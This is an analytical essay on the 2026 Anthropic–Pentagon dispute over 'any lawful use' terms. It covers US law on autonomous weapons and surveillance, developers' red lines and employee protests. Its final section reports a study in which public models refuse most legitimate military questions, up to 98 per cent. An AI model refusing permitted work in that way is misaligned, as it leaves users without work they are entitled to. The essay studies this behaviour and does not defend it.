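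*Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) compares AI developers' restrictions to the "national caveats" that the blogger had to plan around at NATO's headquarters in Kabul. These were limits that each country placed on its own troops. In the blog's example, a district has 2,500 soldiers but only 100 are available for combat. The comparison illustrates well how restrictions accumulate when each contributor sets its own. However, elected governments imposed those caveats, and NATO still accepted the troops.

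It is hard to tell how much the 25 pages restricted in practice. Michael says they banned planning strikes, but he also wrote in his March memo that using Claude in the disputed operation was "clearly permitted", and he told Pirate Wires that the Maduro raid involved strikes. The military may have used Claude for something else in the raid, or Anthropic may have loosened the terms by then. Only two bans remained by the end of the talks, so the complaint about length no longer applied.

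Even two short bans can raise many questions. One might be whether a base's anti-drone laser counts as a fully autonomous weapon if a soldier switches it on at dusk and it fires by itself until morning. A programme office needs the answer before it spends any money, but the company might take weeks to give one, or change its mind the following year. "Any lawful use" would move such questions to the Pentagon's own lawyers, who would still have to decide what the law allows but could apply one standard to every supplier.

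Perhaps the best practical argument for the clause is that it makes usage terms the same for every supplier. Hegseth's memo requires systems to be built so that staff can replace one component, such as a model, without rebuilding the rest. If four suppliers have four usage policies, staff must also check which missions each new model may be used for. A common list of prohibited uses would also solve this problem, if all the suppliers agreed to it.

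### Speed against rivals

In the memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to treat "imperfect alignment" as a smaller danger than moving too slowly. Alignment is how closely a model's behavior matches what the people responsible for it intend. He reasons that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so a force that spends a year on approvals will meet an enemy with newer models. In *When it comes to military AI, there is no second place*, Roughead, a retired admiral, also warns that America could lose the race to China.

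Hegseth gave no evidence for his comparison of the risks, and the measurements ordered in his memo would provide little. They cover deployment speed, usage and "mission impact", but none is specifically of errors. The two risks are also less separate than he implies. From the Pentagon's point of view, a model that refuses a lawful order is badly aligned, and so is one that misidentifies a vehicle, so fielding either sooner is not obviously an advantage.

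Others reject the idea of a race. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* criticises Washington for treating AI as another contest like the atomic bomb or the space race. Maginnis (2026), who has studied security threats for half a century, worries in *We could win the AI war* that the technology is advancing faster than anyone is setting rules for it. The Pentagon can fairly answer that a war can start before the rules are settled, and that people can die because forces have older tools, even if the race has no end. Those are reasons to hurry, but they don't show that usage policies are what slows the Pentagon down. Michael counted three months of hard negotiation with Anthropic, while the security vetting that cleared the company for classified work took 18 months.

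The competition argument also counts against the way the Pentagon treated Anthropic. Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency and now sits on OpenAI's board, as saying "We need Anthropic. We need OpenAI." The 22 former officials warned that sudden doubt about a technology built into so many military systems could disrupt planning and endanger soldiers during operations. Michael answers that depending on one company was itself the danger and that the Pentagon needed time to bring in others, but it could have done that while still using Claude.

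## Why do developers say some limits must stay?

Amodei told CBS that Anthropic supports 98 to 99 per cent of the military's use cases for Claude (Fortune, 2026). He gave his reasons for refusing the rest mainly in two texts. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, describes how AI could help a government seize power or repress its own people. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published the day before Hegseth's deadline, applies some of that reasoning to the Pentagon's demand.

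### What the maker knows about its model

Amodei first makes an engineering argument, writing that today's best models "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". In remarks to CBS transcribed in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026), he said developers have not solved a "basic unpredictability" in the models. An officer who checks each target can catch some of a model's mistakes before they lead to strikes. A fully autonomous weapon fires without that check, and a thousand weapons running the same model may all make the same mistake.

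A developer has seen its model fail at many kinds of work, but it knows much less about military work because it cannot see how the model performs on classified networks. A Google DeepMind researcher quoted anonymously in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) made the more modest claim that companies offer general-purpose models that nobody has trained or evaluated specifically for surveillance or weapons. That is a good reason to test the models before use. Experiments are better evidence of whether a model would fail than the developer's word.

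Even if the developer is right, a warning might be enough, because a commander who knows a model's error rate could reasonably accept it when the alternative is losing a base. Amodei answers that other people are at risk besides the commander, and that Anthropic will not knowingly supply a product that endangers American troops and civilians. He also offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, but said it had not accepted. Michael's account of the anti-drone laser suggests that Anthropic was willing to judge reliability separately for each use. That is sensible engineering, but it is also the case-by-case negotiation that the Pentagon found unworkable.

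### Surveillance that used to be impractical

The argument about surveillance would hold even if the model made no mistakes. Amodei's main example is that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little about a person. Combining them used to take so much of an analyst's time that officials could do it for only a few people, but AI can do it for everyone. In the January essay, he imagines a government recording every conversation held in public, which he thinks would probably be constitutional. Until now, people have been protected mainly because nobody could listen to all those conversations.

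Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to *US Accused of Using AI For Spying, Killer Robots* (borzou, 2026). He and Amodei may mean different things by "mass surveillance". Legal experts told Fortune that the authorities can lawfully buy data from brokers and feed it to an AI system, which would amount in practice to mass surveillance. If Parnell meant only what the law already forbids, his assurance does not cover Amodei's example. If he meant all mass surveillance, including the lawful kind, the ban would barely restrict the Pentagon, apart from arguments over borderline cases such as foreign intercepts that include Americans' messages.

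Amodei does not want companies to fill the gap permanently. He supports new civil liberties legislation, and perhaps a constitutional amendment. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls for closing the data broker loophole and warns that AI can change enormously in the years Congress may take to act. On this view, the contract term is a stopgap, but legislators already know about the loophole, and Amodei himself mentions bipartisan opposition to it in Congress. Congress has debated the practice and left it legal, so a company that bans it is doing more than waiting for the law to catch up.

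### Orders that need fewer people

A ruler has always needed many people to help repress a population, and some of them may refuse. Soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd, and a clerk can leak a list of names. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's help. By March he was warning that a single leader might command ten million drones, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026).

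Better technology could make a drone army less likely to kill the wrong people by accident, but it makes this problem worse because a reliable army would do whatever its controller ordered.

The DeepMind researcher told Fortune that large language models are still too slow and too big to run on a drone. But he worried that contracts signed now set a precedent for more capable systems, and that companies will find it hard to tighten the terms later.

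Developers are also few in number, which is a harder objection for them to answer. If a model refuses unlawful orders because a company trained it to, a small group of employees takes over the check that thousands of soldiers used to provide. Amodei largely concedes this. He lists AI companies among the dangers in his January essay, and in the later one he worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of such capable AI. He suggests giving judges or a legal review panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, and banning their use inside the country. A usage policy can do little of this, so his argument supports legislation more than it supports a contract term.

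### The freedom not to sell

Amodei accepts that the Pentagon may choose suppliers that share its vision, and he claims a similar freedom for Anthropic to decide what it sells. This argument would hold even if Claude were perfectly reliable and the law perfectly up to date, because a company could still decline a contract for work it found objectionable.

Software licences often restrict use, and a customer who dislikes the terms can normally go elsewhere. This weakens the objection that Anthropic wasn't declining to sell, but seeking the Pentagon's business along with a say in how the Pentagon used the product. The argument's main weakness is that it supports Anthropic's freedom to refuse without giving a reason why it should, and another company is equally free to sell without any limits.

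### One temporary limit and one permanent one

Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons is meant to be temporary. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that they currently lack reliable models and proper oversight. A new model might be reliable enough, so his judgement of February 2026 needs fresh evidence with every release. Oversight depends on institutions, which better model training will not create. His statement gave no error rate or test that would end the ban, so a programme manager planning a weapon for 2030 has little basis for predicting whether the ban will still apply.

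The ban on mass domestic surveillance is a matter of principle. Amodei called the practice "incompatible with democratic values", and a more accurate model would only make it more intrusive. A strong privacy law could make the ban unnecessary, but his objection would still apply if a law expressly allowed such surveillance.

Discussing weapons separately from surveillance would have helped the negotiations. Engineers from both sides could have agreed on tests for a weapon, but testing could not have settled whether the government should be able to profile its citizens.

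### What each company refuses

All four companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon in July 2025 have had to decide how far to accept its terms. OpenAI lists three red lines, and the third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores, is not covered by Anthropic's two. Fortune reported the main terms for Google and xAI.

| Company | Mass surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | The Pentagon's "all lawful" terms |
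|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refuses | Refuses fully autonomous weapons for now | Rejected |
| OpenAI | Refuses | Refuses to let its technology direct them | Accepted, alongside its red lines |
| Google | Says its technology "should not be used for" this | Says the same, unless humans have appropriate oversight and control | Accepted, with no veto |
| xAI | No refusal in the reported terms | No refusal in the reported terms | Accepted |

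OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's red lines before it signed a deal with the Pentagon. After a backlash, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. How much OpenAI's red lines bind the Pentagon depends on the contract's wording.

Google's limits are weaker. Experts told Fortune that their wording, "should not", places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, said Google must also remove technical safeguards that interfere with a lawful use. He found no such requirement in the published part of OpenAI's contract, but OpenAI has published less of its contract than Google has.

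Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, after staff protested against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. It removed the pledge in February 2025, which shows that a developer's managers can drop limits the company has set for itself.

### Protests by employees

Many people who build these models wanted their employers to side with Anthropic. In late February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter urging both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 from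 Google, and Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March. Employees of rival companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal.

In April, over 600 Google staff, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wanted Google to turn down all classified work, because otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", Quartz (2026) reported. This is stricter than the position of Anthropic, which accepts classified work and relies on a contract it cannot police.

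Google signed the deal within days. The letter eventually gathered about a thousand names, a small share of the company's workforce, although the DeepMind researcher said many colleagues had never heard of the deal. In 2018, a petition signed by thousands had helped end Google's part in Maven. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that layoffs had since weakened staff, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists staff had used for organising. In May, DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

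### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of US operations against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part. He said that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but that the use had not violated the company's policies (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). He thought the military had obeyed the principle that "a human makes the final decision".

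The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) correctly objected that someone who doesn't know how the model was used cannot know whether the military obeyed the principle. Amodei could only take the military's word that humans were deciding. He could still say with confidence that if Claude helped to pick the target and an officer approved it, nobody crossed a red line.

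There is no public evidence that Claude contributed to the strike. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* relayed a New York Times report that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the US at fault and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. Science Friday reported that officials thought AI was probably not to blame. The case is still a useful test of Anthropic's red line. Suppose a model had used the outdated data to rank the building as a target, and an officer had approved the strike after a glance. The red line bans only uses in which no human decides, so it would not help if the officer had too little time or saw only the same outdated data.

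US Central Command, which ran the war, hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, warns that at that speed a human decision could become a "rubber stamp". Shanahan, the retired general who found Anthropic's red lines reasonable, worries that ambitious officers will use the time AI saves to make more decisions instead of better ones. Amodei told Bloomberg that a more effective military deters wars and that "you basically have to leave policy in the hands of the military decision makers".

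### Too narrow, or none of the company's business

Some critics think Minab shows that Anthropic drew its lines in the wrong place. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* asks why the military was using Claude in Iran at all after the company's "seemingly principled stand". Anthropic can answer that it never opposed decision support. That position is consistent, but it will not satisfy anyone who objects to the bombing itself.

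Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) objects to the unreliability of current models. It also argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants and would make it difficult to hold anyone accountable, and it calls for a treaty to ban and regulate them. Better models might distinguish civilians from combatants more reliably, but they would not by themselves solve the problem of accountability.

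Anthropic's limits also cover less than Amodei's essay. In it, he calls mass propaganda a "bright red line" alongside mass surveillance, and says that using AI for strategic decisions calls for as much care as autonomous weapons. Neither propaganda nor strategic decision-making is among the two exceptions he defended in February. The surveillance ban also protects only people in the United States. If the law allowed it, the military could use Claude to build the same detailed picture of everyone in a foreign city.

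Other critics share the Pentagon's view that an unelected company should not set these limits. Emmanuelle Vaast of McGill University, whose article appears in BOOM's *Anthropic–Pentagon Dispute*, asks what one company's red lines mean for other countries, which had no part in choosing them. Amodei acknowledges that AI companies lack the legitimacy of a state, but argues that a company needs no mandate to decide what it will supply. That argument works reasonably well for two short bans that the customer knows about before it signs.

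It would work less well for the broader limits that the first group of critics want. To stop officers from approving targets too quickly, Anthropic would have to see how they used Claude during operations and judge whether each review was good enough. That would be much closer to the operational role that Michael accused the company of demanding.

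## What does "any lawful use" allow?

An "any lawful use" clause permits whatever the law permits when the model is used, without listing specific uses, so what it allows can change without an amendment to the contract. The most detailed American rules on autonomous weapons are the Pentagon's own. Surveillance of Americans is subject to much older and stronger law, but that law was mostly written for information the government collects itself, and little of it covers information the government buys.

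### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

No federal statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, needs no operator to choose or attack its targets. This definition matches Anthropic's red line almost exactly. A weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and could stop it.

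A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot. The operator may select a specific group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, and let the weapon find it. If she tells the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because she has chosen a general class of target rather than a specific group.

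Both kinds of weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version. American diplomats have defended the wording at the UN, arguing that the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. They have a point, since few people would want a sailor to approve every shot at a salvo of incoming missiles. But a commander can satisfy the standard in advance, by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official said in June 2026 that the department keeps a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but the directive doesn't require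 this.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the development stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the fielding stage. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is the under secretary for research and engineering, so he is one of the three who decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter formal development.

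The reviewers must confirm, among other things, that the weapon attacks only within the area and time its commander intends, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined it. These conditions are demanding if officials apply them properly, but a weapon that meets them can have any degree of autonomy. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 text, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

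Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. The anti-drone laser that fires by itself from dusk until morning is an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, but it falls under an exemption for local defence as long as the soldier can stop it and it shoots only at drones attacking a staffed base. Under the exception that Michael says Anthropic granted, the company would have treated the laser much as the directive does.

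The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The human-judgement standard and the law of war still apply after a waiver, but the procedure for checking compliance beforehand does not. Congress has since required the defense secretary to notify it of such waivers, in a provision reproduced as AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. This lets Congress ask questions about a waiver, but the provision doesn't give it a veto.

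### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed drones or any system that is not a weapon. It applies only to the Pentagon, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that this leaves out the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

The directive's exclusion of non-weapons matters most for language models. A model that ranks buildings for an officer to strike is decision support, and the Pentagon can treat it as ordinary software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the whole chain of software from sensor to strike should count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted that view, the directive would cover the kind of use that Anthropic's red line does not prohibit.

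Another weakness concerns weapons that could already work alone. Just Security, a national security law journal, noted in July that the military fields some of them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review if it has no mode in which it is *intended* to act autonomously, so the exemption depends on the Pentagon's plans for the weapon as well as its capabilities. Commanders need approval to switch to autonomous use, but the switch itself might require only a new instruction to the crew.

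The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update would pose to American troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if it shortened testing or limited human judgement. Just Security described the update as still pending on 24 July. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether Hegseth met it. Any new version could have changed the directive's definitions, review or waiver.

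### The law of armed conflict

American forces must obey the law of armed conflict even if the directive is changed or withdrawn. Its main rules on attacks are distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction means forces may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are practical steps attackers must take to spare civilians, such as checking a target and calling off a strike when the facts change. The United States never ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules most fully, but it accepts the basic principles as binding.

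None of these rules forbids a machine from choosing a target. The duties fall on the people who plan and order the attack, and a commander can meet them with an autonomous weapon if she has good reason to expect it to hit only lawful targets in that place. Suppose the Army wants a drone to circle empty desert for an hour and attack any tank of one enemy model. The 2023 directive would allow this after both reviews, and the law of armed conflict probably would too. Anthropic would refuse to let Claude run the drone. So far, this disagreement over weapons concerns future systems. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

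The gap is smaller in cities. If a commander knows that a model often mistakes buses for military trucks, using it to hunt trucks in a crowded street would be unlawful, whoever supplied it. The law therefore already covers part of Amodei's worry about reliability. But it sets no maximum error rate, and whether commanders have broken it depends on what they could reasonably have known at the time. An officer who trusted a poorly tested model in good faith might not have broken the law, even if the strike killed the wrong people.

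International talks have not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons that binds the United States, and none could bind it without its consent. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, but any country can block a decision because decisions require consensus. An expert group had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to work out elements of possible rules, and the UN secretary-general had asked for a binding treaty by the end of that year. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* noted that a growing number of countries want regulation or a ban.

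### The law on watching Americans

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires the government to get a warrant before it searches. For decades the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they give a company, such as the numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the court made an exception, ruling that police need a warrant to demand a week or more of a phone's location history from the phone company. It called the decision narrow and said it was not considering collection for national security. The police in that case had compelled the company to hand over the records, so the court did not decide whether the government needs a warrant to buy such records.

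The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before conducting electronic surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The law mainly covers intercepting communications and installing devices to monitor people, and buying records that a company already holds usually involves neither.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs much of the intelligence agencies' work that falls outside that act. It lets them collect information about Americans only for an authorised purpose and under procedures approved by the attorney general, and inside the country they must use the least intrusive means feasible. The Pentagon's 2016 procedures allow its intelligence agencies to collect publicly available information, a category that includes information the public can buy.

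The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. It generally bars soldiers from searching houses or arresting people. The Act limits policing, so an analyst who studies data at a desk does not normally break it.

### One city's phones

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency wants to find a foreign spy network in an American city with 500,000 phones. A data broker offers a record of each phone's position every ten minutes, or 72 million records a day. The agency buys six months of records and asks a model to write a profile of each phone's owner, covering home, workplace, habits and regular contacts.

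1. **The broker gathers the records.** Much of this data comes from phone apps whose users tapped "allow". Federal law forbids phone companies and messaging services to give customer records to the government without legal process, but it generally does not stop a broker from selling what it got from an app.

2. **The agency pays.** It intercepts nothing, so it needs no order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Its lawyers must then decide whether *Carpenter* requires a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as requiring one for data that anyone can buy.

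3. **The agency stores the records.** Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's procedures now apply. The agency must tie the purchase to an authorised mission, and because nearly all the phones belong to people who have nothing to do with spying, officials must consider whether so large a collection is reasonable. The officials who decide this work for the Pentagon, and no judge takes part.

4. **The model writes the profiles.** No statute deals specifically with this step. Lawyers have traditionally asked whether the government obtained data lawfully, and have paid less attention to what it then works out from the data. The Privacy Act of 1974 does restrict federal records of how people use their First Amendment rights, so a profile that puts a named person at a mosque or a protest might break it, although the act has exceptions, including one for law enforcement.

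5. **Someone acts on a profile.** If the agency wants to listen to a suspect's calls, it needs a court order. If soldiers go to arrest him, the Posse Comitatus Act applies. Passing his profile to the FBI is much easier, because federal law lets the military share information it collects in the normal course of its operations.

Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance would apply at step 4, where the law sets the fewest limits. AI has also changed this step the most. An analyst who spent an hour on each phone would need about 250 working years to profile the city, while a model could do it in days.

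Civil liberties lawyers would dispute step 2, and they have some support from the courts. In 2021 a federal appeals court stopped Baltimore's police from using aircraft to record movements across the city, because officers could use the recordings to work out where particular people had been. The same reasoning could apply to purchased records. But to bring such a case, someone has to show that the government holds their data, which is hard if the purchase is secret. Until a court rules, the agency follows its own lawyers' reading of the law, so under an "any lawful use" clause those lawyers would in practice decide what the model may do.

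Trump's June memorandum forbids the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but this does not settle whether the purchase is lawful either. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, criticized the memorandum for paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

### Who can change each rule

| Level | Examples | Who can change it |
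|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Fourth Amendment | Congress and the states together, by amendment; courts can reinterpret it |
| Statute | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Posse Comitatus Act, Privacy Act | Congress, with the president's signature or by overriding a veto |
| Presidential order | Executive Order 12333, the June 2026 memorandum | The president alone |
| Department policy | Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's targeting doctrine | The defense secretary and senior officials |

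The law of armed conflict is hard to place in this ranking because no country can rewrite it alone, but each government decides how its own forces interpret it.

The lowest-ranking documents barely count as rules. In 2021 the Pentagon set out six principles for responsible AI in a memo. Alissa Czyz, who reviewed them for Congress's auditors, said the memo is "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

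For a supplier, the important distinction is between statutes and lower-ranking rules. A developer that signs an "any lawful use" clause may be relying on Directive 3000.09 to keep a person involved in lethal decisions. But the Pentagon, its customer, can rewrite the directive, waive the review it requires or declare that a weapon falls outside it, and the developer has no say unless its contract fixes a particular version. It is also doubtful whether breaking the directive would make a use "unlawful". Pentagon staff must obey it, but a supplier probably could not get a court to enforce it.

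The government has already changed other policies on military and national security AI. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it, NDTV reported. The document describes a future move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came out of several years' work. Trump's June memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, which had prohibited uses such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights.

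Policy can also last. The directive has included the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012, and the phrase remained through two changes of president before the 2023 reissue, so a developer could reasonably expect some version of it to stay. But the developer would be relying on the Pentagon's past practice, which officials have a regular opportunity to change at the yearly reviews.

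### Letting elected officials move the limits

The Pentagon's supporters can answer that rules are supposed to change this way. Trump's memorandum attributes public trust in the military to an unbroken line of accountability "from our democratic process through civilian and military leadership". If voters dislike a president's policy on autonomous weapons, they can elect another president. A company's limits can change too, as Google's did, but voters have no say in them. A contract that made the rules of 2026 permanent would also prevent a later government from adopting better ones.

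This is a good argument for changes that the public can see, such as statutes, which Congress passes by recorded vote, and Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon has published. It is much weaker for the April doctrine, which is unclassified but has not been released by the Pentagon, because voters cannot judge a change they have not been told about. The argument is harder for critics of the government's data purchases to answer, because in April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the government from buying records that it would otherwise need a court order to obtain, and the Senate never voted on it.

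In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgement standard and the review process for weapons into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the system record how it selected targets. It would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban autonomous weapons, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill's text on domestic surveillance is less specific than several rival proposals from Democratic senators.

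Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that as of 17 November the full Senate had not taken up the bill, and the House had passed its own version. Staff from the two chambers were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and work starts again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, which based most of its AI provisions on a bill he co-wrote.

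## How often do safeguards block legitimate military work?

A model may decline to help even when a use is lawful and within the contract. Outsiders cannot count refusals on classified networks, so the best evidence comes from a few incidents described in the Anthropic litigation and two 2026 studies of mostly public models. One study found that many models refused most requests, while the other found almost no refusals, mainly because the researchers asked very different questions.

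### Questions chosen to provoke refusals

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones. US Army veterans wrote the 221 questions without AI, and the questions' main author had spent 20 years in Special Forces. Each question had to be realistic, fairly common in military work and likely to be refused. Models tend to refuse questions about violence, terrorism and military technology, which soldiers can hardly avoid. A soldier who protects convoys may need to know how insurgents plan an ambush, for example, but a public chatbot can't tell whether a soldier or an insurgent is asking.

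DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answered more of the questions than any other public model but still left a third unanswered. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest outright refusal rate, at 98.2 per cent.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
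| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT 4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT 5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

These scores bear little relation to the companies' positions on contract terms. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful" terms, yet its GPT 5.2 answered only about nine of 221 questions. Anthropic rejected the terms, and its Claude 4.5 Opus answered about 87, roughly as many as the Google and xAI models in the table. The refusals probably come from the general safety training that all these companies do for public use, rather than from any company's red lines on surveillance or autonomous weapons.

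Newer models sometimes refused more than older ones. GPT 5.2 answered a third as many questions as GPT 4.1. A setting can matter as much as the choice of model. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1 per cent of the questions when it replied directly but only 16.6 per cent when it reasoned first. A unit that switches on reasoning to get better plans could therefore find that the model refuses many more of its planning requests.

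### Refusals, deflections and blank responses

FitzGerald and colleagues first searched each response for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm unable". If a response contained one, a second AI model classified the failure. Refusals cited safety or policy as the reason for not answering, while deflections changed the subject or offered only generalities. A separate category covered cases where the model lacked the information to answer, which is a gap in knowledge and not a safeguard.

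When the researchers used the judge alone, it often marked full answers as refusals because the violent content triggered its own safety training and interfered with its grading. Adding the phrase search reduced this problem but probably created a smaller one, because a vague reply that contains none of the listed phrases would pass as an answer. The three judges they compared agreed at least 98.6 per cent of the time, so the choice of judge hardly matters. All three could make the same mistakes, though, and the researchers had not yet checked them against human labels.

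The researchers counted blank responses separately because these probably came from a filter outside the model, such as a classifier. This matters to a military customer because a filter is much easier to remove than a trained refusal. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned nothing for 12.8 per cent of the questions. Removing the filter could have raised its answer rate to 59.4 per cent at most, or less if the model itself would have refused some of those questions. GPT 5.2 returned no blanks, so removing such a filter would have changed nothing.

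### How far the results apply

The effect of a 95 per cent refusal rate on these questions depends on how much of a unit's work resembles them. Suppose an intelligence section sends a model 1,000 requests a week, and 20 of them resemble the veterans' questions. At the rates in the study, GPT 5.2 would leave about 19 of the 20 unanswered and Claude 4.5 Opus about 12. If both models handled everything else, they would fail on 1.9 and 1.2 per cent of all requests. The section's commander might barely notice, but an analyst who works only on bomb-making networks might find either model useless. The veterans tried to choose common questions, but the study did not measure what share of real requests resemble them.

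Small changes to the questions also had a large effect on how often models answered. The researchers had three AI models write variations on the veterans' questions and kept the best 1,500. Every model answered a larger share of these than of the originals, perhaps because the machine-written versions were tamer. GPT 5.2 answered 15.9 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus 53.7 per cent. The models ranked in much the same order on both sets, so the study is better evidence of which models refuse more than of how often any of them would refuse a particular military unit.

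None of the general-purpose models tested was a government version. OpenAI, Google and xAI had reportedly agreed to lift their ordinary guardrails for unclassified Pentagon work, and Anthropic trains separate models for national security customers, so military staff may meet fewer refusals than the study suggests. Developers also have reasons for caution with a public model that don't apply to a military one, because anyone can use it, and they may be right not to let it answer some of the "legitimate" questions. Outsiders can't easily judge this because the researchers released only one of their three sets of questions, which was machine-written.

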